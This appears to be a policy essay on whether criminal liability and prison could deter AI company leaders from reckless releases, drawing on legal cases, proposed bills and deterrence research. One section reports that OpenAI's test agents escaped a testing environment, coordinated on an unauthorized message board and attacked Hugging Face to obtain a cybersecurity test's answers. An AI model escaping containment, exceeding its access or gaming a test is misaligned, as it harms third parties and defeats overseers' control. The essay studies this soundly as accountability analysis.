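Fear of death also deters leaders much less in a race. A leader who believes that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous AI won't expect to survive by waiting. The catastrophe would harm the leader equally whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the decision about when to release. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In his model, making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. A private penalty does still affect the decision, because it falls only on the company or person responsible.

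Tan also argues that a penalty can reduce the risk of extinction even though no one could enforce it afterwards. A leader can't know whether a failure would kill thousands of people or everyone, so fear of punishment for the smaller disaster also makes the larger one less likely.

However, in Tan's two-player model, the penalty must be at least twice as bad for each player as the catastrophe to stop all dangerous releases. If the catastrophe includes the leader's own death, few people would consider life in prison twice as bad. Tan also suggests making the winner share the prize, so that there is less reason to be first. His result depends on the loser getting almost nothing, and a smaller penalty could be enough if coming second were still worth a lot.

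### The people a leader needs

A leader who ignores the threat of prison still depends on people who may take it seriously. Engineers have to skip tests, managers have to approve the release, and somebody may have to sign a false report. Most of them have much less power and money to gain than the leader does, and some could go to prison themselves.

For example, suppose ten people must help hide a failed safety test, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 40%, but it would be 80% if a criminal law raised each person's chance of refusing to 15%. Colleagues often influence each other, so the real effect could be smaller or larger, but the law can make the plan much riskier without changing the leader's mind.

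Terrorist groups depend on supporters in a similar way. Dugan and Chenoweth think governments can often do more by influencing a group's supporters than by punishing its members. They mention an Armenian group that quickly reduced its attacks after losing the support of the Armenian diaspora.

AI leaders already have to care what their employees think. OpenAI's Greg Brockman apologized publicly after a $25 million political donation caused an uproar inside the company, according to Huxiu. Tan notes that in 2024 several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies, including OpenAI, because they thought the companies were putting commercial deadlines ahead of safety.

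Dangerous work can still attract people who share the leader's beliefs, and the employees most likely to object may be the first to leave. A criminal law would give the remaining staff a reason to refuse such work even if they disagree with the critics. It could also make investors ask for proof that the company ran its tests, since they could lose a lot of money if its leaders were arrested. But employees and investors will take the threat seriously only if they think prosecutors could win a case.

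## How likely is it that an AI leader would go to prison?

An AI leader would go to prison for a reckless act only if several things happened. Someone has to notice the act, and it has to be a crime. Prosecutors have to charge the leader personally, not just the company, and prove guilt. The judge has to impose a prison sentence, and the leader has to serve it. The chance of prison is the product of the chances of these steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

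| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the act | 50% | 50% |
| A crime covers it | 40% | 20% |
| Prosecutors charge the leader | 20% | 4% |
| They prove guilt | 60% | 2.4% |
| The judge imposes prison | 70% | 1.7% |
| The leader serves the sentence | 80% | 1.3% |

These numbers are illustrative. Each step could plausibly happen, but the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 75, or 1.3%. Under the logarithmic model, an Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion would turn down a 10% rise in wealth only if the chance of prison were at least about 2%, so 1.3% isn't quite enough. In the earlier example where cutting safety was itself a crime, a 30% chance of prison deterred anyone who would accept less than 120 years in prison to win the race. A 1.3% chance would deter only those who would accept less than about five and a half years.

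Improving the weakest step helps most. Raising the chance of a charge from 20% to 40% doubles the chance of prison, while ensuring that every convicted leader serves the full sentence raises it by only a quarter. Optimism also compounds, so a leader who underestimates each of the six chances by a fifth will put the overall chance of prison at about a quarter of its true value.

A disaster would make prison more likely. If everyone noticed it and the chance of a charge rose to 60%, the chance of prison would be about 8%, but that figure applies only if a disaster happens.

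### Which crimes could cover an AI leader?

State laws on frontier AI are of little use to prosecutors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a company's first violation, but neither law creates a crime for which its leaders could go to prison. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, adds yearly independent audits from 2028 and appears to rely on civil penalties too. The company would pay any such penalty, and $1 million is 0.005% of one Anthropic co-founder's stake.

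Prosecutors would therefore have to charge AI leaders under laws written for other purposes. If people died, the obvious charge would be homicide. Recklessly causing a death carries up to 15 years in prison in New York, while involuntary manslaughter carries up to four in California. Someone is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway without good reason.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that criminal guilt is hard to prove against the maker of a dangerous product. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives knew the design was dangerous and kept it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company in 1980. A conviction would have cost Ford at most $30,000, and no executive would have gone to prison because prosecutors had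 charged only the company. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They instead charged the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and got probation.

Prosecutors did better against Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbor in their San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times, and people had repeatedly warned Knoller about them. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them, but still walked them without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court held that this crime requires awareness of endangering someone's life, but not awareness that death is highly probable. A leader who ignored dozens of specific warnings about a model might be in a similar position.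 But Knoller was walking the dogs herself, while a chief executive is usually several levels of management removed from a failure to test a model.

Fraud and false statements are probably easier to prosecute, because they don't require a death. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important carries up to five years in prison, and wire fraud carries up to 20. Wire fraud has to be aimed at somebody's money or property, so misleading investors can qualify, but misleading the public about safety doesn't automatically qualify. Anthropic and SpaceX are now listed companies, so their leaders also sign securities filings and can go to prison for wilfully lying in them.

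In the example above, a provable lie would raise the chance that a criminal law covers the act from 40% to nearly 100%, and the chance of prison to about 3.4%. These chances would not rise for a leader who is reckless but honest about it.

AI leaders are less likely to go to prison for crimes that other people commit with their models. To convict someone of helping with a crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person wanted it to succeed, not just that they knew about it. Just Security contrasts the cases against Backpage, a classified-ads site, and FedEx. Five Backpage officers pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial after staff rewrote prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. Prosecutors said FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but FedEx treated those pharmacies like its other customers. The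 government dropped that case four days into the trial. An AI company that sells the same model to everyone looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine allows a leader to be convicted without proof of what he knew or wanted. The Supreme Court used it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975) to uphold the convictions of two company presidents for their businesses' violations of food and drug law. John Park ran a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove that Park had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to, but not that he intended it or took part in it. An officer can still avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, as Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026)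 notes.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine would fit AI companies well, since their leaders usually have the power to delay a release. But the penalties are light. Park paid $250, the maximum for a first offence of this kind is a year in prison, and the few executives who have gone to prison under the doctrine have mostly served months. The doctrine also needs a statute that doesn't require a guilty mind, and Congress hasn't passed one for frontier AI.

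### What did the leader know, and what caused the harm?

An optimistic leader is harder to convict as well as harder to deter. Somebody who sincerely believed that a model had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster didn't knowingly take a serious risk, even if the belief was foolish. Prosecutors can use emails and internal warnings to show that a leader knew the risk was serious. They can also argue wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts. But the public warnings that several leaders have signed about AI causing human extinction show only that they knew about the danger in general, not what was wrong with a particular model.

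It may also be unclear whom to charge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. At an AI company, one team might build a test environment and another run the test, while the chief executive approves only the budget and the release date. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, make the problem worse because they can do things that none of these people expected.

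Prosecutors in a homicide case then have to connect the leader's decision to the deaths. Suppose a company skipped a test that would have caught a fatal flaw 60% of the time. There is a 40% chance that the disaster would have happened anyway, which is more than enough for reasonable doubt. Prosecutors don't have to prove this connection if the crime is skipping the test or lying about the result.

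### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest thing to a test of current law began on July 16, 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 carried out the attack. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

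Even the first step in the chain, noticing an incident, is far from certain. OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face told it days later, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that the company has since acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

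Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Slabe also cites a legal analysis that found the new state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report the attack. California's law, for example, makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death or injury, and the agents hadn't physically hurt anyone.

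Officials soon took an interest anyway. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). California sent its own subpoena that month and sued on November 16.

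California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is civil, and the defendants are two OpenAI entities, not executives. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They would be far larger if it counted every misled user as a violation.

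A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued the same two entities for breaking California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies partly on a new state law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But that law covers claims by injured plaintiffs, so it would probably help little in a criminal trial.

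As of October 13, prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the attack (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that he would not consider a charge under current law.

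The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession. This doesn't really contradict Bailey, because the agents did everything a criminal hacker would do, but no human had the intent the crime requires.

This excuse may not last. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents could do. This resembles the case against Knoller, whose dogs had caused about 30 earlier incidents, and OpenAI has now acknowledged more than 80. If its agents attacked another company, prosecutors would have a stronger case. But they would still have to find a person who knew enough, and someone could know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are breaking into a particular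 system.

Florida has come closer to pursuing a leader personally, though over a different matter. It has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman for allegedly hiding serious risks of ChatGPT from the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The lawsuit can cost Altman money but can't send him to prison. However, News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reports that state officials had expanded the investigation behind the suit to consider criminal charges.

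### The proposals of 2026

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a new crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, anyone who tries to violate or get around these rules could face the prison sentence. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve them. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

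These would be conduct-triggered offences, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a disaster or prove what caused it. The new department would also monitor frontier systems, making violations easier to notice. If these changes raised the chance that the act is noticed to 80% and the chance that it is a crime to 90%, with the other steps unchanged, the chance of prison would rise from 1.3% to 4.8%. That would deter the logarithmic co-founder from seeking a 10% rise in wealth, but deterring someone who could go from $10 billion to $20 billion would take a 14% chance.

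Unclear definitions could make prison much less likely. Models already match people at many tasks, so a leader could argue that a new model isn't superintelligent, or that nobody can tell what the ban covers. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. The summary also omits what prosecutors would have to prove about a defendant's state of mind.

The bill's supporters include several employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders argues that leaders who admit they are losing control of their technology shouldn't be allowed to make it more powerful.

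Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill tells the government to seek an agreement, but the pause wouldn't depend on one. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, wants "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Others think warnings of doom are a form of hype and distract from the harm AI is already doing, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports.

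The sponsors announced the bill on September 23, before it had a number, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have a narrower bill that responds to the attack on Hugging Face. It would amend the federal hacking law so that a developer could be criminally liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent it knew, or should have known, could hack. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could prosecute. Murphy says executives could go to jail, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

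A "should have known" standard would remove much of the difficulty of proving a leader's state of mind, at least for hacking. But Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply the same way to every technology. Hawley's support for new AI rules also puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

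Slabe's proposal would punish the company instead. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, including for internal use, and that the system had caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe thinks the company should have to prove this because it knows more about its own safeguards than anyone else. British law already puts the same burden on large organizations that fail to prevent fraud committed for their benefit.

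Other reformers would make conviction easier. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI like an employee, so that the company is liable for what the AI does. Slabe objects that a court would still have to find a guilty state of mind somewhere, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Krook wants strict liability offences for developers. Slabe replies that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and would discourage useful work.

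Slabe's proposal covers companies, which can't go to prison, so it does little to change a leader's own chance of going there. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. Legislators could extend the proposal to individuals. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws under which company officers can get up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death.

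The economist Dean Baker thinks existing law is enough if state prosecutors are willing to use it. In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), he imagines an AI that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes, or one that falsifies clinical trial data so that regulators approve a dangerous drug. He doesn't expect the Trump administration to prosecute AI companies in the public interest, or to regulate them well. He argues that the leaders should face the consequences when something goes wrong, since they are endangering other people for money.

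Relying on the states does increase the number of people who could bring a case. If an accident harmed people in 20 states, and prosecutors in each had an independent 3% chance of charging a leader, there would be a 46% chance that at least one state did. In practice, these decisions wouldn't be independent, because the prosecutors would all be looking at the same evidence.

Baker's comparison with drunk driving also shows a weakness in his proposal. Police can arrest drunk drivers before they hit anyone, because driving over the blood alcohol limit is a crime and a simple test can prove it. AI companies have no such limit, so state prosecutors would usually have to wait for a disaster and then prove recklessness, which Indiana failed to do when it prosecuted Ford.

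### Pardons

Even a leader who receives a long sentence may not serve all of it. Federal prisoners can earn about 15% off for good behavior, which reduces 20 years to 17, but a presidential pardon can remove the whole sentence. In March 2025, Donald Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck company Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors. Milton was free while appealing his four-year sentence, so he never went to prison. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him pay investors about $680 million. Milton and his wife had donated more than $1.8 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort, though we don't know whether that affected the decision.

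In October 2025, Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. The White House described the prosecution as part of the previous administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Zhao had already served his four-month sentence, so the pardon spared him no prison time, but it removed some of the lasting consequences of a conviction. Failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering program is also one of Slabe's precedents for making it a crime to fail to prevent harm.

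Two cases are too few to estimate how likely a president would be to pardon an AI leader, especially after a disaster that killed many people. But a long sentence gives a prisoner more chances of a pardon. Twenty years cover five presidential terms, so if there were a 10% chance of a pardon in each, the chance of getting one would be 41%. A president can also pardon someone before prosecutors file charges, but only for things the person has already done.

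The Constitution lets the president pardon only federal crimes ("Offences against the United States"). State governors or pardon boards decide on pardons for state crimes, and a state can generally prosecute somebody for the same act even after a presidential pardon. This is a good reason to involve state prosecutors, as both Baker and the Hawley–Murphy bill would do.

However, state sentences may be much shorter. A leader who thinks there is an 80% chance that a friendly president would pardon them immediately can expect to serve an average of four years of a 20-year federal sentence. Four years is also California's maximum sentence for involuntary manslaughter.

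## What happened when other executives faced prison?

No frontier AI leader has stood trial for an unsafe decision, so the evidence on whether prison would deter one comes from studies of other people. The most careful studies cover ordinary offenders, who have little in common with AI company founders. Executives are a closer match, but researchers have rarely been able to separate the effect of the threat of prison from the effects of everything else that happens to executives who break the law.

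### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in *Deterrence* (2013) and found that increasing police presence consistently reduces crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later chapter of the same title, he picked out five convincing studies of the threat of prison itself.

| Who faced the threat | What changed | Result |
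|---|---|---|
| People with unpaid court fines | A short spell in jail became very likely unless they paid | Many more paid |
| Californians with two "strikes" for serious crimes | A third would bring 25 years or more | Arrest rates about 20% lower than among similar people with one strike |
| Felons in Richmond, Virginia | Much longer federal sentences for gun crimes | No apparent effect |
| Young people in Florida | Adult courts and penalties from age 18 | A tiny drop in offending, easily due to chance |
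| Young men across the US | Adult courts and penalties from the age of majority | They thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely, but no clear drop in crime |

People with unpaid fines responded strongly to a short jail term that was almost certain. The Californians faced one of the harshest penalties in the country, and police still arrested them about 80% as often. Nagin concludes that deterrence rises quickly as short sentences get longer, then levels off. If AI leaders respond the same way, raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would add very little deterrence.

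Nagin also argues that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the chance of going to prison. People who are arrested can lose their friends, job and reputation whatever the court later decides. The earlier estimate of an AI leader's chance of prison gave every step from detection to serving the sentence equal weight, but by this argument the early steps matter more. They could also be very expensive for the founder of a listed company. If criminal charges lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, for example, a co-founder with a $20 billion stake would lose $2 billion before the trial started.

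There is less evidence on the speed of punishment. A paper published by NSI (2025) ranks it second in importance, after likelihood and before severity. Nagin notes that researchers have paid far less attention to speed, partly because it is hard to measure. He adds that its effect is unclear even in theory, since some people might rationally prefer to get a prison term over with.

### Managers and corporate crime

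Executives have more time to plan than car thieves do, and more to lose, so long sentences might deter them more effectively. Researchers can study this by asking people what they would do. In 1996, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students short stories about managers who were tempted to fix prices, pay bribes, falsify sales figures or break pollution rules. They randomly varied the details of the stories, including the risks to the manager, and the students rated how likely they would be to do the same.

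Students who thought the act was seriously wrong gave little weight to what they might gain or lose by it. Those with weaker moral objections were less willing to offend when threatened with punishment or with losing other people's respect. An AI leader who sees nothing wrong with skipping a test would belong to this second group. But a hypothetical bribe is easier to refuse than a real one, and none of the students stood to gain a billion dollars, as an AI leader might.

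Studies of real companies are less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime through laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy or combinations of these. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations worked better, so prison may need to be combined with inspectors and other penalties.

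This is weak evidence against prison, because the studies covered such different things. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the same team, warns about pooling studies when researchers don't agree on what corporate crime is. An average that mixes fines for pollution with charges for false accounting is a poor guide to how a founder would react to the threat of 20 years in prison.

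### What happens to managers who get caught

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for misleading accounts in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them explicitly fired. Many also lost money on their shares, paid fines or faced restrictions on future employment. About 28% faced criminal charges, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

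These people had already been caught. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. They based this on the extra frauds found at former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed in 2002, when new auditors and regulators examined those companies unusually closely. If 28% of the frauds that come to light led to criminal charges against a given manager, the chance of charges would be about 9%. The true figure is probably lower, since many detected frauds never lead to an enforcement action. Still, 9% is higher than the 4% in the earlier illustration for an AI leader.

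The chance may have fallen since. According to Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026), federal prosecutors in two of the main offices for such cases brought 51 financial fraud cases in 2025, the fewest in a decade and below the ten-year average of 73. Sentences for white-collar crime as a whole are also much shorter than the maximums. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court records, puts the median prison term between 1986 and 2024 at six months and the average at 19 months.

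These managers lost their jobs far more often than they went to prison, so the threat of losing their jobs may have deterred them more. That threat is much weaker for founders who control their companies. Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs at better-governed companies, and Musk's board can't easily fire him because he controls most of the votes.

### Signing under threat of prison

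After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to personally certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. The false certification is itself the crime, so prosecutors don't have to show that anybody lost money. Executives at Anthropic and SpaceX certify only their companies' accounts this way, not the safety of their models.

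Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates increased from 1987 until the Act, then fell significantly. But executives also began to change the business itself more often to hit their targets, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These changes can hurt a company more than manipulating estimates does, but they are usually legal.

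AI leaders could make a similar switch. If lying about a safety test becomes a serious crime but running a weak test does not, a leader can run a weak test and report the result honestly.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in accounting came from the threat of prison. The same Act created a regulator for auditors, required companies to assess their internal controls, protected whistleblowers and raised the maximum sentence for wire fraud from 5 years to 20. In the next few years, judges sentenced WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers to 25 years and Enron's Jeffrey Skilling to 24, though a judge later cut Skilling's term to 14. Any of these could have made executives more careful.

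Just before the Act took effect, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. This was the closest thing to a separate test of certification. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not executives signed on time. Investors apparently learned little from an executive's willingness to risk prosecution. But the accounts were already published, so the study can't show whether signing makes executives more honest.

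Prosecutors also lost the first trial of a chief executive under the certification rule. The defendant was Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the company's accounts, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. His signature vouching for the accounts did not prove that he knew they were false.

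### Price-fixing

The best evidence that prison deters executives comes from cartels, groups of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The United States banned cartels in 1890, but *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2011) reports that nobody went to prison for joining one during the next 70 years. Congress made joining a cartel a felony in 1974, with a maximum of three years in prison, and raised the maximum to 10 years in 2004.

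Judges also sent a larger share of antitrust defendants to prison, up from an average of 37% in the 1990s to 80% in 2009, according to Hammond (2010), *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades*. The average prison term rose from 8 months to 24.

Scott Hammond ran criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. In a 2005 presentation, *Ten Strategies For Winning The Fight Against Hardcore Cartels*, he said his office had recently discovered "numerous cartels" that broke the law around the world but stayed out of the US market because they feared detection and punishment there. In *Criminal Enforcement Of Antitrust Laws*, Barnett (2006), the head of the division, said more specifically that the executives wanted to reduce their risk of going to jail.

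If this is right, the same executives broke the law where prison was unlikely and obeyed it where prison was a real danger. That would be much better evidence than a comparison between honest and dishonest executives, who may differ in many other ways.

The timing is also consistent with this. For most of the 1990s, foreign executives who pleaded guilty in US cartel cases could avoid prison because prosecutors needed their cooperation. During those years, a group of vitamin manufacturers fixed prices country by country around the world, including in the United States. In May 1999, one of the group's Swiss executives became the first foreigner to accept a US prison term for an international cartel, and more than 40 others had followed by 2010. The cartels that avoided the US market were discovered after this change.

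But the prosecutors didn't name the cartels or say how many there were, and they had an interest in showing that their work was effective. American law also lets a cartel's victims sue for three times their losses. Werden and colleagues describe the United States as the only country with extensive experience of both prison and private lawsuits, so a cartel might avoid the country because of the lawsuits. In the same presentation, Hammond called jail the single greatest deterrent, but he said only that these cartels feared US "detection and sanctions", which could mean prison, fines or lawsuits.

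Executives seem to see prison differently from fines. Werden and colleagues quote one who told a former head of the division that his company could take care of him if he lost money, but could do nothing for him if he lost his liberty. Two law professors, Robert Lande and Joshua Davis, valued a year in prison at $2 million for these defendants and thought even that was too high. Werden and colleagues object that some defendants had spent more than $2 million on lawyers to stay out of prison and would have paid much more in fines.

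Severe penalties did little on their own to deter executives. In the 1990s the FBI secretly recorded meetings of a cartel that sold lysine, an animal feed additive. The executives clearly knew they were breaking the law, and they made fun of the authorities. Price-fixing already carried up to three years in prison, but Hammond says they kept meeting because they weren't afraid of getting caught.

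Punishment became more likely after 1993, when a new policy began allowing the first company to report a cartel to escape prosecution, along with any employees who cooperate. About one company a year came forward under the older, less generous policy, and the rate rose nearly twentyfold under the new one. Investigations helped by such companies have produced more than 90% of the fines imposed since 1996. The threat of prison makes the offer more attractive, because executives want to confess before someone else does. A more severe penalty can therefore also make punishment more likely. The simple formula *p* × *D* leaves out this effect because its two terms are separate.

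Werden and colleagues argue that the threat of prison can stop a cartel without frightening everyone involved, because one person's refusal may be enough to ruin it, as in the earlier example of ten people hiding a failed safety test.

Sceptics point out that cartels haven't gone away. *The United States Department of Justice Antitrust Division's Cartel Enforcement* (Connor, 2008) found that discovered cartels were increasing in number and size. Connor later argued that companies often reoffend, which the same three officials disputed in *Recidivism Eliminated* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2011). More discoveries could mean more cartels or better detection, and an informer policy was bound to increase detection. The economist Joseph Harrington notes in Competition Policy International's *Cartels Recent Developments* (2022) that authorities can count only the cartels they convict, not those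 they deter.

Other countries have copied the penalties but rarely used them. Stephan's *An empirical evaluation of the normative justifications for cartel criminalisation* reports that about 25 jurisdictions had made serious cartel offences a crime by 2017, but that there had been few convictions outside the United States and even fewer prison terms. PYMNTS reports that Australian prosecutors, doubting they would win, dropped a criminal case against Citigroup and Deutsche Bank that could have sent executives to prison. Stephan also cites a 2010 study for the British competition authority that found criminal penalties deterred more than fines, although by then only one British cartel case had led to prison sentences.

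American prosecutors say they still intend to seek prison sentences for antitrust crimes. According to Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026), the Antitrust Division opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, and the number of prison days courts imposed rose by more than 1,200%. An increase that large requires a very low starting point, so an executive who looked at the previous year's record would have had little reason to fear prison.

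### When a mine explodes or a bank fails

The explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010 is a closer parallel to an AI accident than price-fixing, which costs people money but rarely kills them. Massey Energy owned the mine, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, received regular reports of safety violations there. He had also secretly recorded his own phone calls, and prosecutors played some of the recordings to the jury at his trial.

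Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to break mine safety rules and with lying to investors and regulators about Massey's safety record, but not with causing the explosion. In December 2015 the jury convicted him only of the conspiracy, a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. The other charges could have added up to 30 years. The judge imposed the full year and a $250,000 fine, the most the law allowed. The fine was about 1.4% of the $17.8 million Massey had paid him in 2009.

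The case shows that prosecutors can convict a chief executive of a conduct-triggered safety offence even when they can't tie a decision to the deaths, but that a conviction achieves little if the maximum sentence is low. Several of Blankenship's subordinates received longer sentences than he did, including a security chief who got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. Blankenship didn't enter prison until six years after the explosion.

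There is no good way to tell whether his sentence made other mine owners more careful. Eight American coal miners died in accidents in 2016, the year he went to prison, down from 48 in 2010, but fifteen died in 2017. The industry had shrunk, and inspectors had become stricter after the explosion, long before the trial.

Prosecutors had much more success against Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America. His company shipped peanut products contaminated with salmonella and faked the certificates that said they were safe. The outbreak in 2008 and 2009 killed nine people, and in 2015 a judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. His sentence was far longer than Blankenship's, even though far fewer people died, largely because the faked certificates let prosecutors prove he had defrauded his customers.

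After the 2008 financial crisis, the British Parliament made it a crime for senior managers to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison. The law took effect in March 2016 and doesn't cover earlier decisions, so it can't be used against the bankers whose conduct prompted it. Prosecutors have to prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, that the manager's conduct fell far below what was reasonable, and that the decision did cause the failure.

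Nobody appears to have been prosecuted under this law in its first ten years, but there have been few opportunities. In March 2023, the Bank of England used its emergency powers to rescue Silicon Valley Bank's British arm by selling it to HSBC for £1. But the trouble had started at the American parent, so it would have been hard to blame it on a decision made in London.

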